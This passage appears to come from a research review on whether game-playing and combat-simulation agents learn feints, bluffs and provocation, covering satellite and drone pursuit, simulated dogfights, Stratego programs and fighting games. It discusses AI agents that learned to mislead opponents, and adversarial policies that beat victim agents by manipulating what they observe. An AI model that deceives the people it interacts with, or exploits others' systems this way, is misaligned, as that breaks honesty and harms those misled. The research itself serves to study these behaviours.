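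### Later studies of orbital pursuit

Dang's group has continued working on the problem. In *Intelligent strategy resolution methods and mechanism analysis*, Zhao, Sun and Dang study two pursuers chasing one evader with short, separate burns. In *Delta-V-Based Cooperative Strategies for Orbital Two-Pursuer One-Evader Pursuit–Evasion Games*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues base the pursuers' cooperation on delta-v, the total change in speed that a satellite's propellant allows.

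The study closest to a repetition of the 2022 experiment is *Simulation Research Based on Spacecraft Collaborative Combat Mode* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by other researchers at the same university. They used MADDPG to train a cluster of satellites to use as little fuel and time as possible. When the pursuing and evading satellites performed equally well, the distance between them stayed constant, which the researchers describe as a Nash equilibrium. A constant distance doesn't prove an equilibrium, because one side might still gain from a manoeuvre that training never found. When the satellites differed in number and performance, the pursuers learned to capture the evader. The abstract doesn't mention a feint.

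Most other studies measure how well or how quickly agents learn to win. In *Terminal-guidance based reinforcement-learning for orbital pursuit-evasion game of the spacecraft* (2023), Geng, Yuan and colleagues trained a pursuer and an evader against each other and reported how often the pursuer succeeded. In *Consistency Intelligence Control Method for Coordinated Pursuit of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2025), Liu, Cao and colleagues reported the capture rate and training speed of a variant of MADDPG. *A Nonfixed Duration Turn Based Orbital Game Algorithm* (2026) added two new reward terms and reported better task performance and faster training than several other methods.

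These measures can't reveal deception, because a capture counts the same whether the pursuer fooled the evader or outran it. Feints may have occurred in these simulations without anyone recording them.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for Multi-Spacecraft Long-Distance Orbital Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2026) includes an analysis of "behavioural deviation", which examines what happens when behaviour changes, to check that the learned policies were robust. The paper reports that the policies were effective and met all the constraints. Its abstract doesn't mention feints.

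*Satellite Chasers* (2024) addresses the possibility that a trick works only against one opponent. An evader has to visit a randomly chosen area and return while two chasers try to block or hit it. The researchers trained the evader against several deliberately different sets of chasers so that it could cope with unfamiliar ones. If chasers could still lure it, their success would be harder to attribute to a quirk of one target.

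*Convex Pursuit-Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (2026) cites a 2025 study that uses a neural network with memory to predict an opponent's strategies in orbital pursuit. Researchers can compare such a prediction with the hunters' next move, which they cannot do with a policy that only outputs thrust commands.

Eddy and colleagues note that several earlier orbital studies varied some of the game's conditions, but all assumed that every player had perfect information. Under that assumption, hunters can feint but can't mislead other players about their position.

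OrbitalGym, the simulator that Eddy and colleagues built, can also give each side noisy or limited sensors. Each side then estimates the other's position with a filter that treats the opponent's unseen burns as zero on average. If the hunter drifts away, the target's filter therefore predicts that it will keep drifting. If the hunter then burns back towards the target, researchers can measure how wrong the prediction was and whether the target had acted on it.

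## Do aircraft and drones trained in simulation learn to feint?

Some simulated drones make movements that look like feints. The clearest recent report of them is *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* by Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), who trained one drone to catch another in a net and write that the fleeing drone learned to feint. They describe how it moved but did not measure whether its movements fooled the pursuer. Studies of simulated dogfights between aircraft offer even less evidence of feinting. They name few tactics, and in some of them the agents barely learned to fight.

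### A drone with a net

Both drones are equally agile quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. The pursuer carries a rigid round net and captures the evader by bringing the net close enough to the evader's centre. The smaller of two simulated arenas measures 8 × 8 × 5 m.

Each drone has its own policy, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A hundred times a second, the policy receives the drone's own velocity and orientation, the other drone's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. It returns a total thrust and three rates of rotation. The policy has no memory, and its observations contain no errors.

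The reward has these main parts:

- A capture gives the pursuer 10 points and costs the evader 10.
- At every step, the pursuer loses 0.001 points for each metre between its net and the evader, and the evader gains the same amount.
- A drone that hits the ground or leaves the arena loses 30 points, and its opponent gets nothing.
- The evader loses points for flying close to a wall.

There are also small penalties for touching the other drone and for violent commands. The wall penalty exists because an evader can quickly learn to stay near the walls, where the pursuer risks the 30-point penalty by following. This tactic exploits the pursuer's reward but doesn't mislead the pursuer, which always has the evader's position.

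Nothing in the formula favours feinting, and the drones had no human flights to imitate, so any feint they learned was emergent. It would also have to be quick, because the discount factor is 0.99 per step. A capture one second away counts for 37% of its full value, and one five seconds away counts for less than 1%. A swerve that delays capture by a second is therefore worth learning, but a long pretence of retreat, like the one reported in the satellite chase, would receive almost no reward.

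Training took about an hour and a half on one computer. At first the pursuer found a quick way to catch an evader that could barely fly. Then the evader learned to escape, and the pursuer's return fell sharply until it found another way to catch the evader. The advantage shifted between them several times.

In the larger arena, which measures 40 × 40 × 14 m, the trained pursuer and evader were probably far from a Nash equilibrium, although Gavin and colleagues take the eventual levelling-off of returns as a sign that the policies were approaching one. The trained pursuer caught the trained evader in 66.5% of episodes, but caught an evader that merely hovered in only 20.7%. The trained evader could therefore have avoided many captures by changing only its own policy.

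The researchers' explanation is that the pursuer had rarely or never encountered a stationary target. Without a memory, it could not detect that this one was staying still, so it flew as if the target might flee at any moment. The hovering evader benefited from this wrong prediction in the pursuer's policy. But the researchers had programmed that evader to hover, and the trained evader never learned that hovering worked.

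### How the evader escaped

For each pairing of pursuer and evader, Gavin and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to ten seconds. They compared the trained pursuer with two fixed rules. One flies straight at the evader's current position, and the other adapts a steering rule from guided missiles. Against the trained evader in the small arena, the results were:

| Pursuer | Caught the evader | Crashed or left the arena | Ran out of time |
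|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the evader | 58.3% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Adapted missile rule | 37.7% | 59.8% | 0.1% |
| Trained pursuer | 78.8% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The paper counts a pursuer's crash as an escape, and nearly all the escapes were crashes. Neither fixed rule takes the walls into account, so an evader that turned sharply near the edge of its zone could send a pursuer following either rule out of the arena without feinting. The evader got no reward for the crash itself, but it still benefited because the episode ended before it could be captured and lose 10 points.

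The trained pursuer had learned to avoid the walls and crashed much less often, but it still crashed about six times as often as it ran out of time. The escape rate, like the capture rates in the orbital studies, is therefore weak evidence about feinting.

### What Gavin and colleagues mean by a feint

Gavin and colleagues use the word "feint" twice. In a caption, they describe one pictured flight path as "a sudden stop followed by a feint", alongside a vertical escape, a dive and a sharp turn. In the text, they list feints with sudden stops, high accelerations and other evasive moves. They identified feints by watching the flights, and they don't define the term, count the feints, or report how often the pursuer missed after one.

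If the evader stops, leans left and then darts right, whether the lean was a feint depends on how the pursuer responds. If the pursuer also leans left, it has to undo the lean before it can follow, which gives the evader more time. If the pursuer keeps its course, the evader's lean gains nothing and may have been an accident.

Drones are fairly likely to make movements that look like feints by accident. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so correcting a bad tilt can look like a deliberate change of direction. The training settings also include a small bonus for randomness, which helps the agent explore but can leave unnecessary movement in its flight.

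On the other hand, the simulation has most of the conditions a feint needs to work. It models the speed of the motors and the delay in transmitting commands, so the pursuer always responds a little late, which can matter when the two drones are only a few metres apart. The pursuer also responds partly to the evader's current velocity, which a brief false move changes at once.

Gavin and colleagues add that the pursuer learned to anticipate the evader's manoeuvres. They saw it make catches while rolled or pitched by more than 45 degrees, and it learned to use both sides of the net on an evader that slipped behind it. If the pursuer did anticipate, feints are more plausible, because a pursuer that moves early can move the wrong way. Anticipation would also explain how a feint could keep working against an opponent that was learning too. But steep banking alone doesn't establish anticipation,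 since a drone has to bank steeply in any fast turn.

The researchers also tested the policies, without further training, on a real drone in an indoor arena of the same size. The drone played the pursuer, while the evader was simulated on a ground computer that received the drone's position from a motion-capture system and sent it commands by radio. The pursuer made seven catches in 28 seconds and did not crash. This is good evidence that the pursuer's flying carries over from simulation, but it isn't evidence of a real feint, because the evader was simulated and the paper's account of these flights doesn't mention a feint.

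### Few named tactics in air combat

In *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play*, Sun, Piao and colleagues (2021) trained air-combat agents to choose between options, such as whether to fire, and to make continuous adjustments. They reported that the agents adapted to one another's tactics and that new strategies emerged "that surpass the level of experts". They don't name a tactic in the abstract, and beating experts wouldn't show that a strategy was misleading, since agents could also win through better timing or steadier aim.

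Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, list this work under missile combat beyond visual range, so the work isn't strictly a study of dogfighting. They also note that the simulator shows each aircraft exactly where its opponent is and uses radar only to lock on and guide missiles.

The survey's overview covers 22 studies, 12 of them within visual range. It compares their missions, algorithms, simulators, use of radar and public code, but not the tactics that emerged. Only three of the 12 close-range studies restrict what the agents can observe. Pierron and Lahire also report that many studies pit identical aircraft against each other. Agents have little to bluff about when both sides fly the same aircraft and can see everything.

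The designers usually chose the styles of fighting that the survey names. The agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated fighters, switched among three trained policies called aggressive, conservative and control zone. Another system combined offensive, defensive and aggressive shooting policies. These names describe what the designers wanted each policy to do. Only six of the 22 studies have public code, so outsiders usually can't inspect the program to see whether a manoeuvre was emergent.

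In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of fighters on a flat map, at constant altitude. Each aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping, and a third policy, the commander, chooses between them. In one example, the researchers describe the aircraft as flying in circles to get behind their opponents.

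This circling is a standard dogfighting move. The reward encouraged it by giving more points for destroying an enemy the further its nose pointed away from the attacker, with the most for an attack from behind, so the circling is not emergent in the strict sense. It also doesn't depend on deception, since it can work against a pilot who knows what the attacker is trying to do.

The commander could also produce something very like a feigned withdrawal. It receives 0.1 points for ordering an escape when a nearby enemy is pointing at the aircraft and the aircraft is facing away, and the same for ordering an attack when the aircraft is pointing at a nearby enemy. Because it chooses again after at most ten time steps, an aircraft might run from an enemy, turn to point at it, and attack. On a map this would look like a trap, but the escape and the attack are rewarded separately, and the pursuer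 need not have been deceived.

The best commander won 63.7% of three-against-three fights and lost 16.2%, and it ordered an attack in 87.1% of its decisions. Its opponents had trained policies for fighting and escaping but switched between them at random. This makes them poorly suited to studying lures, because an enemy that turns to fight may do so by chance.

The agents could bluff only about their ammunition. Selmonaj and colleagues describe the game as one of perfect information, but the fighting policy does not observe an enemy's remaining ammunition, so an aircraft with an empty cannon could bluff by flying at an enemy. In one set of tests, most of the agents' remaining losses came when two aircraft flew straight at each other, both firing, with equal chances of a kill. The agents had apparently not learned a reliable way to lure the enemy off a head-on course.

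### Dogfighters that landed no shots

Greco, in *ACE*, a master's thesis from Milan, gives a useful null result. Greco trained two fighters against each other in a realistic flight simulator, keeping one policy fixed while the other learned. The policies had a form of memory. Under a zero-sum reward, neither aircraft hit the other once in ten test fights. Greco then gave the two aircraft separate rewards that did not sum to zero, and they began to score hits:

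| Reward | Opponent's state | Training fights, roughly | Average hits per fight, first and second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Visible | 2,500 | 0 and 0 |
| Separate | Visible | 2,500 | 6.7 and 2.5 |
| Separate | Visible | 55,000 | 15.0 and 1.7 |
| Zero-sum | Partly hidden | 2,500 | 0 and 0 |
| Separate | Partly hidden | 2,500 | 2.5 and 4.0 |

In theory, misleading an opponent should be most useful in a zero-sum fight with hidden information. In Greco's version, both aircraft finished most of the training fights almost undamaged. Greco suggests that the agents failed to reach firing positions or learned to avoid losing instead of trying to win. Hidden information made learning harder because different situations looked the same to the agent. A bluff depends on the opponent mistaking one situation for another, but here that confusion seems to have kept both sides from fighting.

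The result shows that an incentive to mislead is not enough to produce feints. An agent has to learn to fly, close in and shoot before it can benefit from one. The result doesn't show that a zero-sum reward prevents feints, because Greco gave only the separate rewards a long training run and used a single random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in training. Another seed or more training might have led to real fights.

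The problem with the longer run was that the first aircraft landed about nine times as many shots as the second. Greco's simpler simulation was even more one-sided, with averages of 0.18 and 4.10 hits. If the stronger aircraft had feinted, its success would have been weak evidence that the feint worked, because it was beating a weak opponent anyway. Greco recommends training against a mixture of earlier policies and opponents with different styles, which is close to the method *Satellite Chasers* used for its evader.

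In the introduction, Greco describes a dogfight as a contest with an opponent that "reacts, deceives, and counters". The discussion of the trained agents' fights covers positioning, hits and avoidance, but not deception. Greco also warns that a poor reward can produce aimless circling or indecisive chasing. An aircraft that approaches and turns away in a plotted flight path may therefore never have learned to finish an attack, rather than have learned to feint.

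### A human lure and a backward missile

The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* (2023) describes a well-known flight trial in which the human, not the machine, tried to deceive. The human tried to bait the machine into chasing a target too low and hitting the ground, but the machine won.

A pursuer can avoid a trap without recognising it. In the drone study, the penalty for a crash is three times the reward for a capture, so training discourages the pursuer from following an evader into the floor, whatever the evader is trying to do. The Chinese researchers cited two advantages of their machine that would also help in a fight without deception. They said its "superior calculation ability" let it predict the course of the fight more accurately, and that it could turn sharply without the risk of blood draining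 from a pilot's brain.

By contrast, an AI-controlled aircraft in a simulated hypersonic fight reported the same year relied on speed and position rather than deception. It got ahead of a much slower enemy and fired a missile backwards at it, which surprised people because fighters normally try to get behind an opponent. The enemy aircraft would have been too slow to get out of the way even if its pilot had known the plan in advance.

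### Flight tests with full-size fighters

By late 2026, AI software had flown full-size fighters in the United States and Sweden, with a pilot on board to take over if necessary. In September 2023, agents trained by machine learning flew the American aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in close-range practice fights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The US defence research agency DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 but did not say who won. The US Air Force is extending this work through a project called VENOM, which is meant to test autonomy software on a group of F-16s.

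The manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E in Sweden in May and June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire during practice engagements beyond visual range, including some against a real Gripen D.

The public announcements of the X-62A and Gripen E flights focus on safe control and the software's ability to handle a real aircraft in a fight. They describe no feint, lure or other misleading manoeuvre by the software.

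## What do combat games show about feints and bluffs?

Combat games can give firmer evidence of bluffing than flight simulators, because their rules specify exactly what each player can't see. Anyone can check a match record to find out what a piece really was and what the opponent could have known about it. Matches are also plentiful, and strong human players are available as opponents. In a game as small as the one with the weak attacker, researchers can calculate how often a player should bluff and compare a program's bluffing rate with that figure.

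The last comparison is rarely possible in games that people play for fun. The usual measure is exploitability, or how much an opponent could gain by playing the best possible reply to a policy. Calculating it for Stratego is intractable, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Most claims about bluffs in larger games therefore still come from people watching the play.

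### What Stratego players hide

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Both can see where the enemy pieces stand, but not what they are. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³. A Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands.

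Stratego players learn the identities of enemy pieces gradually. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. Movement also reveals information. Bombs and the Flag never move, and only a Scout can cross several squares in one turn, so a Scout posing as the powerful 10 has to advance one square at a time.

### How DeepNash learned

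DeepNash's self-play started from scratch, without any human games to imitate. Ordinary self-play in a game of this kind tends to circle the equilibrium, as the two learners did in the bluffing game. DeepMind's researchers prevented this by changing the reward during training. If a player makes move a and its opponent makes move b, the player's reward becomes

r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b)/π′_ref(b))

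Here r is the ordinary reward, π and π′ are the two players' current policies, π_ref and π′_ref are fixed reference policies, and η (eta) sets the strength of the change. A player loses reward for making a move much more probable than its reference policy does, and gains reward when its opponent does the same. For example, if η is 0.2 and a player makes a move with probability 0.9 when its reference policy gives it 0.3, the player loses 0.2 × log 3, or about 0.22, in reward.

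With this change, learning settles at a single point instead of circling. That point isn't an equilibrium of the original game, so the algorithm uses it as the new reference and starts again. In simple games where each player moves once, the series of points provably approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates each step. The researchers say that DeepNash converged to an approximate equilibrium, but they could not calculate its exploitability, so the claim is based largely on how well it played.

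DeepNash does not look ahead by simulating future moves, and it has no separate model of the opponent's hidden pieces.

### Three bluffs and some kept secrets

The DeepNash researchers give three examples of its bluffing from matches against people. One is the Scout that chased an 8 as if it were the 10 and ended up capturing a Spy. In another, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 attacking it. In the third, DeepNash brought a Scout up to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. The apparent threat helped DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later, and kept the 5 from capturing the Scout and revealing that it wasn't a Spy.

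The lost 8 is weaker evidence of a false belief than the lost Spy. A player might attack an unknown piece, knowing it could be the 10, because the gamble is worth taking on average. A player who loses that gamble has not necessarily been misled. The researchers say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way. They don't count the bluffs or test whether DeepNash would have won less often without them.

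The evidence that DeepNash learned the value of keeping secrets is better, because it also estimates who is winning. In one match it had lost a 7 and an 8, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed, while the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were known. DeepNash put its own chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another match it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but that wasn't one of the three moves its policy might play. The researchers think it was protecting the identity of the 9, which is concealment rather than bluffing.

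DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the games site Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that the result overstates DeepNash's strength, because the best players had mostly left the site by then. The remaining opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable weakness. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

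### A stronger Stratego program

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that is clearly better than the top human players. In 2025 it played Pim Niemeijer, whom they call the most decorated Stratego player of all time, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Ataraxos also learned by self-play. To keep it from cycling between strategies, its designers made large changes to the policy early in training and small ones later. They also added a penalty for straying too far from random play, and reduced that penalty over time. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these predictions to generate possible arrangements, plays out each candidate move many times, and adjusts its policy slightly towards the moves that did well.

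The second network estimates what the opponent has, not what the opponent believes. The network that chooses moves, however, receives a crude estimate of what the opponent might believe about its own pieces. For each piece, the input includes the probability that it would seem to be a Scout, a Spy and so on to an opponent who assumed that the arrangement and moves were random. Nobody has shown that Ataraxos uses this information to bluff.

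The series is a good test of whether the program relied on surprise. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for habits to exploit. If its bluffs had worked only on someone who had never seen them, he should have learned to call them. His single win suggests he found no reliable weakness, though it doesn't show how much the bluffs contributed. Players also thought Ataraxos was unusually good at defending, punishing mistakes and playing for position.

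Those players' impressions are the main evidence about its bluffing. They found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. They said it used some bluffs less than people do, and used others that people consider too risky to try. Sokota and colleagues report these observations without counts, but they have published their code and the records of the 20 games, so other researchers could count how often an unrevealed piece behaved like a different one and what the opponent did next. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can generate new DeepNash games to study in the same way.

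Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time. The Bombs protect the Flag, but if Ataraxos always placed them there, an opponent could search for the Flag by looking for Bombs. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* distinguishes this kind of random mixing from deception.

Bluffing matters even more in Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of the game with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. Niemeijer played two of these series, losing the first by 26 games to 21 against a version of Ataraxos that didn't look ahead, and the second by 31 to 14 against a stronger version that did. His experience with the first version evidently didn't help enough to make up for the second's greater strength.

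A trick that works against one opponent can fail badly against another, as an experiment with Ataraxos's look-ahead shows. Ataraxos normally limits how far the look-ahead can move it from its trained policy. When the researchers removed this limit, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had with no look-ahead. They explain that the program had begun to exploit peculiarities of its own network, which plays the opponent in the look-ahead, and that other opponents did not have these peculiarities.

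Strong play in a war game with hidden information is, by itself, weak evidence of bluffing. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The abstract describes the program's results and training methods but doesn't mention any bluffs.

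### Simulated wrestlers and kickers

Players in physical contests between simulated bodies can hide less, but they can still conceal what they will do next. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in four games. In one, a kicker tries to get a ball past a defender. In another, two wrestlers try to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. Each agent trained with PPO against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

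The researchers describe two behaviours as attempts to fool an opponent. When the kicker nears the ball, it moves quickly left and right "to fool the defender". In one training run of the wrestling game, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent tried to fool it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring.

Both behaviours were emergent. Agents gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. For roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, they also received smaller rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving towards the ball. None of these rewards was for swaying or sidestepping. The early reward for wrestlers favoured staying near the centre of the ring, so agents could not have learned from it to wait at the edge.

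Bansal and colleagues watched the agents play and concluded that the kicker fooled the defender. They don't report how often the defender moved the wrong way, or how often the kicker scored with and without swaying. They do say that the defender learned to respond to the kicker's motion, which a feint requires. But a two-legged agent may also sway to keep its balance or line up a kick.

The sidestep might work without fooling the opponent. A heavy wrestler charging towards the edge can't stop at once, so it may leave the ring even if it sees its opponent moving. It was misled only if it charged because it expected its opponent to stay put. The researchers say that different training runs often led to different behaviours, but not how many runs produced either of these two.

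### Boxing robots

More recent work has produced better fighters but no better evidence of feints. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box in simulation, then ran the policies on two real robots. They first recorded professional boxers and trained a network to reproduce the movements, using about 30 minutes of motion, half of which was mirrored copies. Another network learned to produce such movements from 32 numbers. The boxing policy chooses those numbers, so it picks among human-like movements instead of controlling 29 joints directly.

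The final policy won 76% of its simulated bouts against a policy that used the same movements but had trained only against its opponent's latest version. The researchers say this second policy kept cycling between strategies, as self-play theory predicts for such games. They also measured balance, smoothness, and how much of the time a robot faced its opponent from striking distance. They checked pictures of the fights for familiar boxing moves such as slips and counters, but didn't measure feints.

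The researchers measured landing rate, the share of attempted strikes that hit with a force of more than 10 newtons, and the best policy scored 68.5%. If the software counted fake jabs as attempts, using them to set up real punches would lower a boxer's score. A fake jab would also be hard to call emergent, because the professionals may have thrown some while being recorded, and training continued to reward the robots for imitating the professionals' movements.

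### A fighting game with a hidden charge

Footsies is a simple two-player fighting game that is well suited to studying feints. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) turned it into a training environment. A player hit by a special attack loses the round. Players can launch a special attack by holding down the attack button for 60 frames (one second) and then releasing it. The opponent can't see how far the charge has progressed, so a player could bluff by moving forward as if it had a special attack ready.

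The researchers can also set the agents' reaction time. By default, an action takes effect 8 frames after the agent chooses it, or about 0.13 s. An ordinary attack can hit 4 frames after it begins, so an agent can't wait to see it before blocking and has to predict it. The researchers found that play became purely reactive with no delay and almost random with a very long one. This fits the argument that feints need an opponent that has to commit early, although McDonald and colleagues report no feints at any setting.

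Researchers measured how often four kinds of trained policy won, and how well each performed against specialists, which were new agents trained to beat it. A specialist's results give a lower limit on a policy's exploitability, since a better specialist might win by more. All four kinds won few rounds against the specialists. One kind beat two of the others in direct matches but lost most consistently to the specialists, so a winning record doesn't show that a policy is close to equilibrium.

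The policies also hardly ever used one of the two special attacks, which requires a direction as well as a full charge. Random play produces this sequence about 0.001% of the time, so the agents seldom had a chance to learn from it. One type of policy learned the attack for a while and then lost it. A pretended charge would gain little against an opponent that had rarely met a real one. Agents used the attack much more when the researchers added actions that make charging easier, so that version of the game would be the better place to look for bluffs.

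### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Two often repeated claims about larger games are best treated as unconfirmed. One is that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, learned to feint. The other is that OpenAI's 2017 agent for one-on-one matches of the fantasy combat game Dota 2 learned to fake attacks.

Related papers by researchers at the two companies don't settle the matter. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* discusses bluffing in Stratego, but its summary of AlphaStar covers only the training, in which several agents learned at once against a changing mixture of all their policies. Bansal and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, mention the 2017 Dota 2 agent as an example of self-play producing behaviour far more complex than the game itself, but they don't give a faked attack as an example of that behaviour.

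Self-play could produce feints in StarCraft II and Dota 2, since both games hide information and demand quick decisions. That is a reason to look for feints, but evidence of them would have to come from recorded matches. In StarCraft II, a convincing example would show defenders leaving one place to meet a force at another, and a second force then attacking the place they had left. In Dota 2, it would show the opponent dodging or retreating from an attack that the agent had started and then cancelled.

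### Making an opponent malfunction

An agent can also win by changing what its opponent sees, without making the opponent expect the wrong action. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this with agents trained by Bansal and colleagues. They kept one agent, the victim, fixed and trained a new opponent, the adversary, against it, rewarding the adversary only for winning. The adversary trained for less than 3% as long as the victim had.

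The clearest case is a game in which a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing the blocker, fell to the ground in a contorted position and never learned to stand up. The runner failed to reach the line in 86% of games against this adversary, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a typical starting position. The runner then could not see what the blocker was doing. The blocker's success rates were:

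| Blocker | Against a runner that sees it | Against a masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost completely protected it from the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it.

This result alone doesn't distinguish a malfunction from a feint, because a feint also fails against an opponent that can't see it. Two further findings point to a malfunction. Adversaries produced very different activations, or internal signals, in the victims' networks than normal opponents did. And opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in the blocking and wrestling games, which suggests that the adversaries won by using particular positions found in training, not just by looking unfamiliar.

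The difference matters because a defender that falls for a feint is working as it should. If a kicker leans left but shoots right, a goalkeeper who dives left has made a wrong prediction but responded correctly to it. The runner's failure is hard to explain in the same way, since a blocker lying on the ground poses no obvious threat that would make the runner's response correct. In the wrestling game, where a player that falls over loses at once, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of cases.

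The two weaknesses should also respond differently to training. A goalkeeper that learns to ignore every lean will be late for real kicks, so even a good one can remain somewhat vulnerable to feints, but a runner loses nothing obvious by learning to run past a body on the ground. When Gleave and colleagues trained victims further against a particular adversary, the victims learned to resist it. The researchers then repeated the attack and found a new adversary that could beat the retrained victim, this time by physically interfering with it.

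## Do trained agents provoke their opponents?

The evidence that trained agents provoke their opponents is weaker than the evidence that they mislead them. To establish provocation, researchers have to show that the opponent responded to the agent's action and that the agent gained from the response. An attack that would have helped the agent even if the opponent had done nothing doesn't count, however aggressive it looks, and neither does one that drew a response that left the agent worse off.

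### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The boldest flying by a trained agent in a public contest came in the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams entered, and DARPA held the final event in August 2020. The programs first fought agents supplied by the organisers, then each other, and the top four reached a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company, won. Its agent, trained by reinforcement learning, also beat a US Air Force F-16 instructor five fights to none, as *AI Versus Ace* reported the following week.

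The fights were one against one, with guns only. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, describe the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Each aircraft began with a health of 1, and at a distance of r feet it lost

(3000 − r)/2500

per second. At 2,000 feet that is 0.4 a second, and at 800 feet it is 0.88. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

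Under this rule, a head-on pass can destroy both aircraft. If they fly straight at each other, each keeping the other in its cone, and the gap closes at v feet per second, each loses 1250/v of its full health as the gap shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500. If each flies at 625 feet per second (about 370 knots), v is 1,250 and both run out of health just as the gap reaches 500 feet. The last 300 feet account for 12% of the distance but 23% of the damage, so an aircraft that breaks off at 800 feet does almost a quarter less damage than it could have.

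Heron's agent used the merge, the moment when two fighters meet head-on, as a chance to fire. Brett Darcey, who helped build the agent, told the BBC in *What will future aerial dogfights look like?* that the programs did not have to follow Air Force doctrine.

Human pilots learn to avoid head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules bar in practice fights. The rules also require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, a pilot 500 feet from the other aircraft has 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision. Shooting down the other aircraft doesn't remove the danger, because its wreckage can still hit the pilot's aircraft.

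The instructor flew in a virtual-reality headset and was in no danger, so habit probably restrained him more than fear did. Hunt writes in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that the instructor tried to control the fight and avoid unlikely shots that would lose him energy, while the agent took any shot it could get. The agent also knew his exact position at all times, which it would not have known in a real aircraft. Pope and colleagues report that four agents beat the instructor, including their own, which also won 5–0. The format evidently suited software, apart from any advantage Heron gained from its head-on attacks.

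### The runner-up's three policies

Pope and colleagues built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin. Its three specialised policies differed in their rewards and, in one case, in the positions from which they began their training fights:

- The control-zone policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent, into a region from which the opponent could hardly escape. Retired fighter pilots helped design this reward.
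- The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at close range. It learned to fire from the side and head-on, which often left it open to a counter-attack.
- The conservative shooter earned the same for near and distant hits. It learned to hold a position from which it could keep scoring, even if slowly.

A fourth policy chose which of the other three should fly the aircraft ten times a second. It learned to use them in different proportions against different opponents, such as a copy of itself and an aircraft that moved at random. It therefore learned to adapt to how its opponent flew, which is different from learning to change how its opponent flew.

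In the final, Lockheed's agent usually lost in the first head-on exchange, and Heron's agent usually survived with very little health. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away. Inside 800 feet, it broke off to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept approaching. When Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange, it gained a commanding position.

Heron's agent therefore drew a response that may have helped it. If Lockheed's agent had kept firing inside 800 feet, the extra damage could have destroyed Heron's agent, which had little health left. But breaking off also gave Lockheed's agent its advantage in the fights it survived, and Heron's agent gained from the attack mostly through the damage it did directly.

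### The game of chicken

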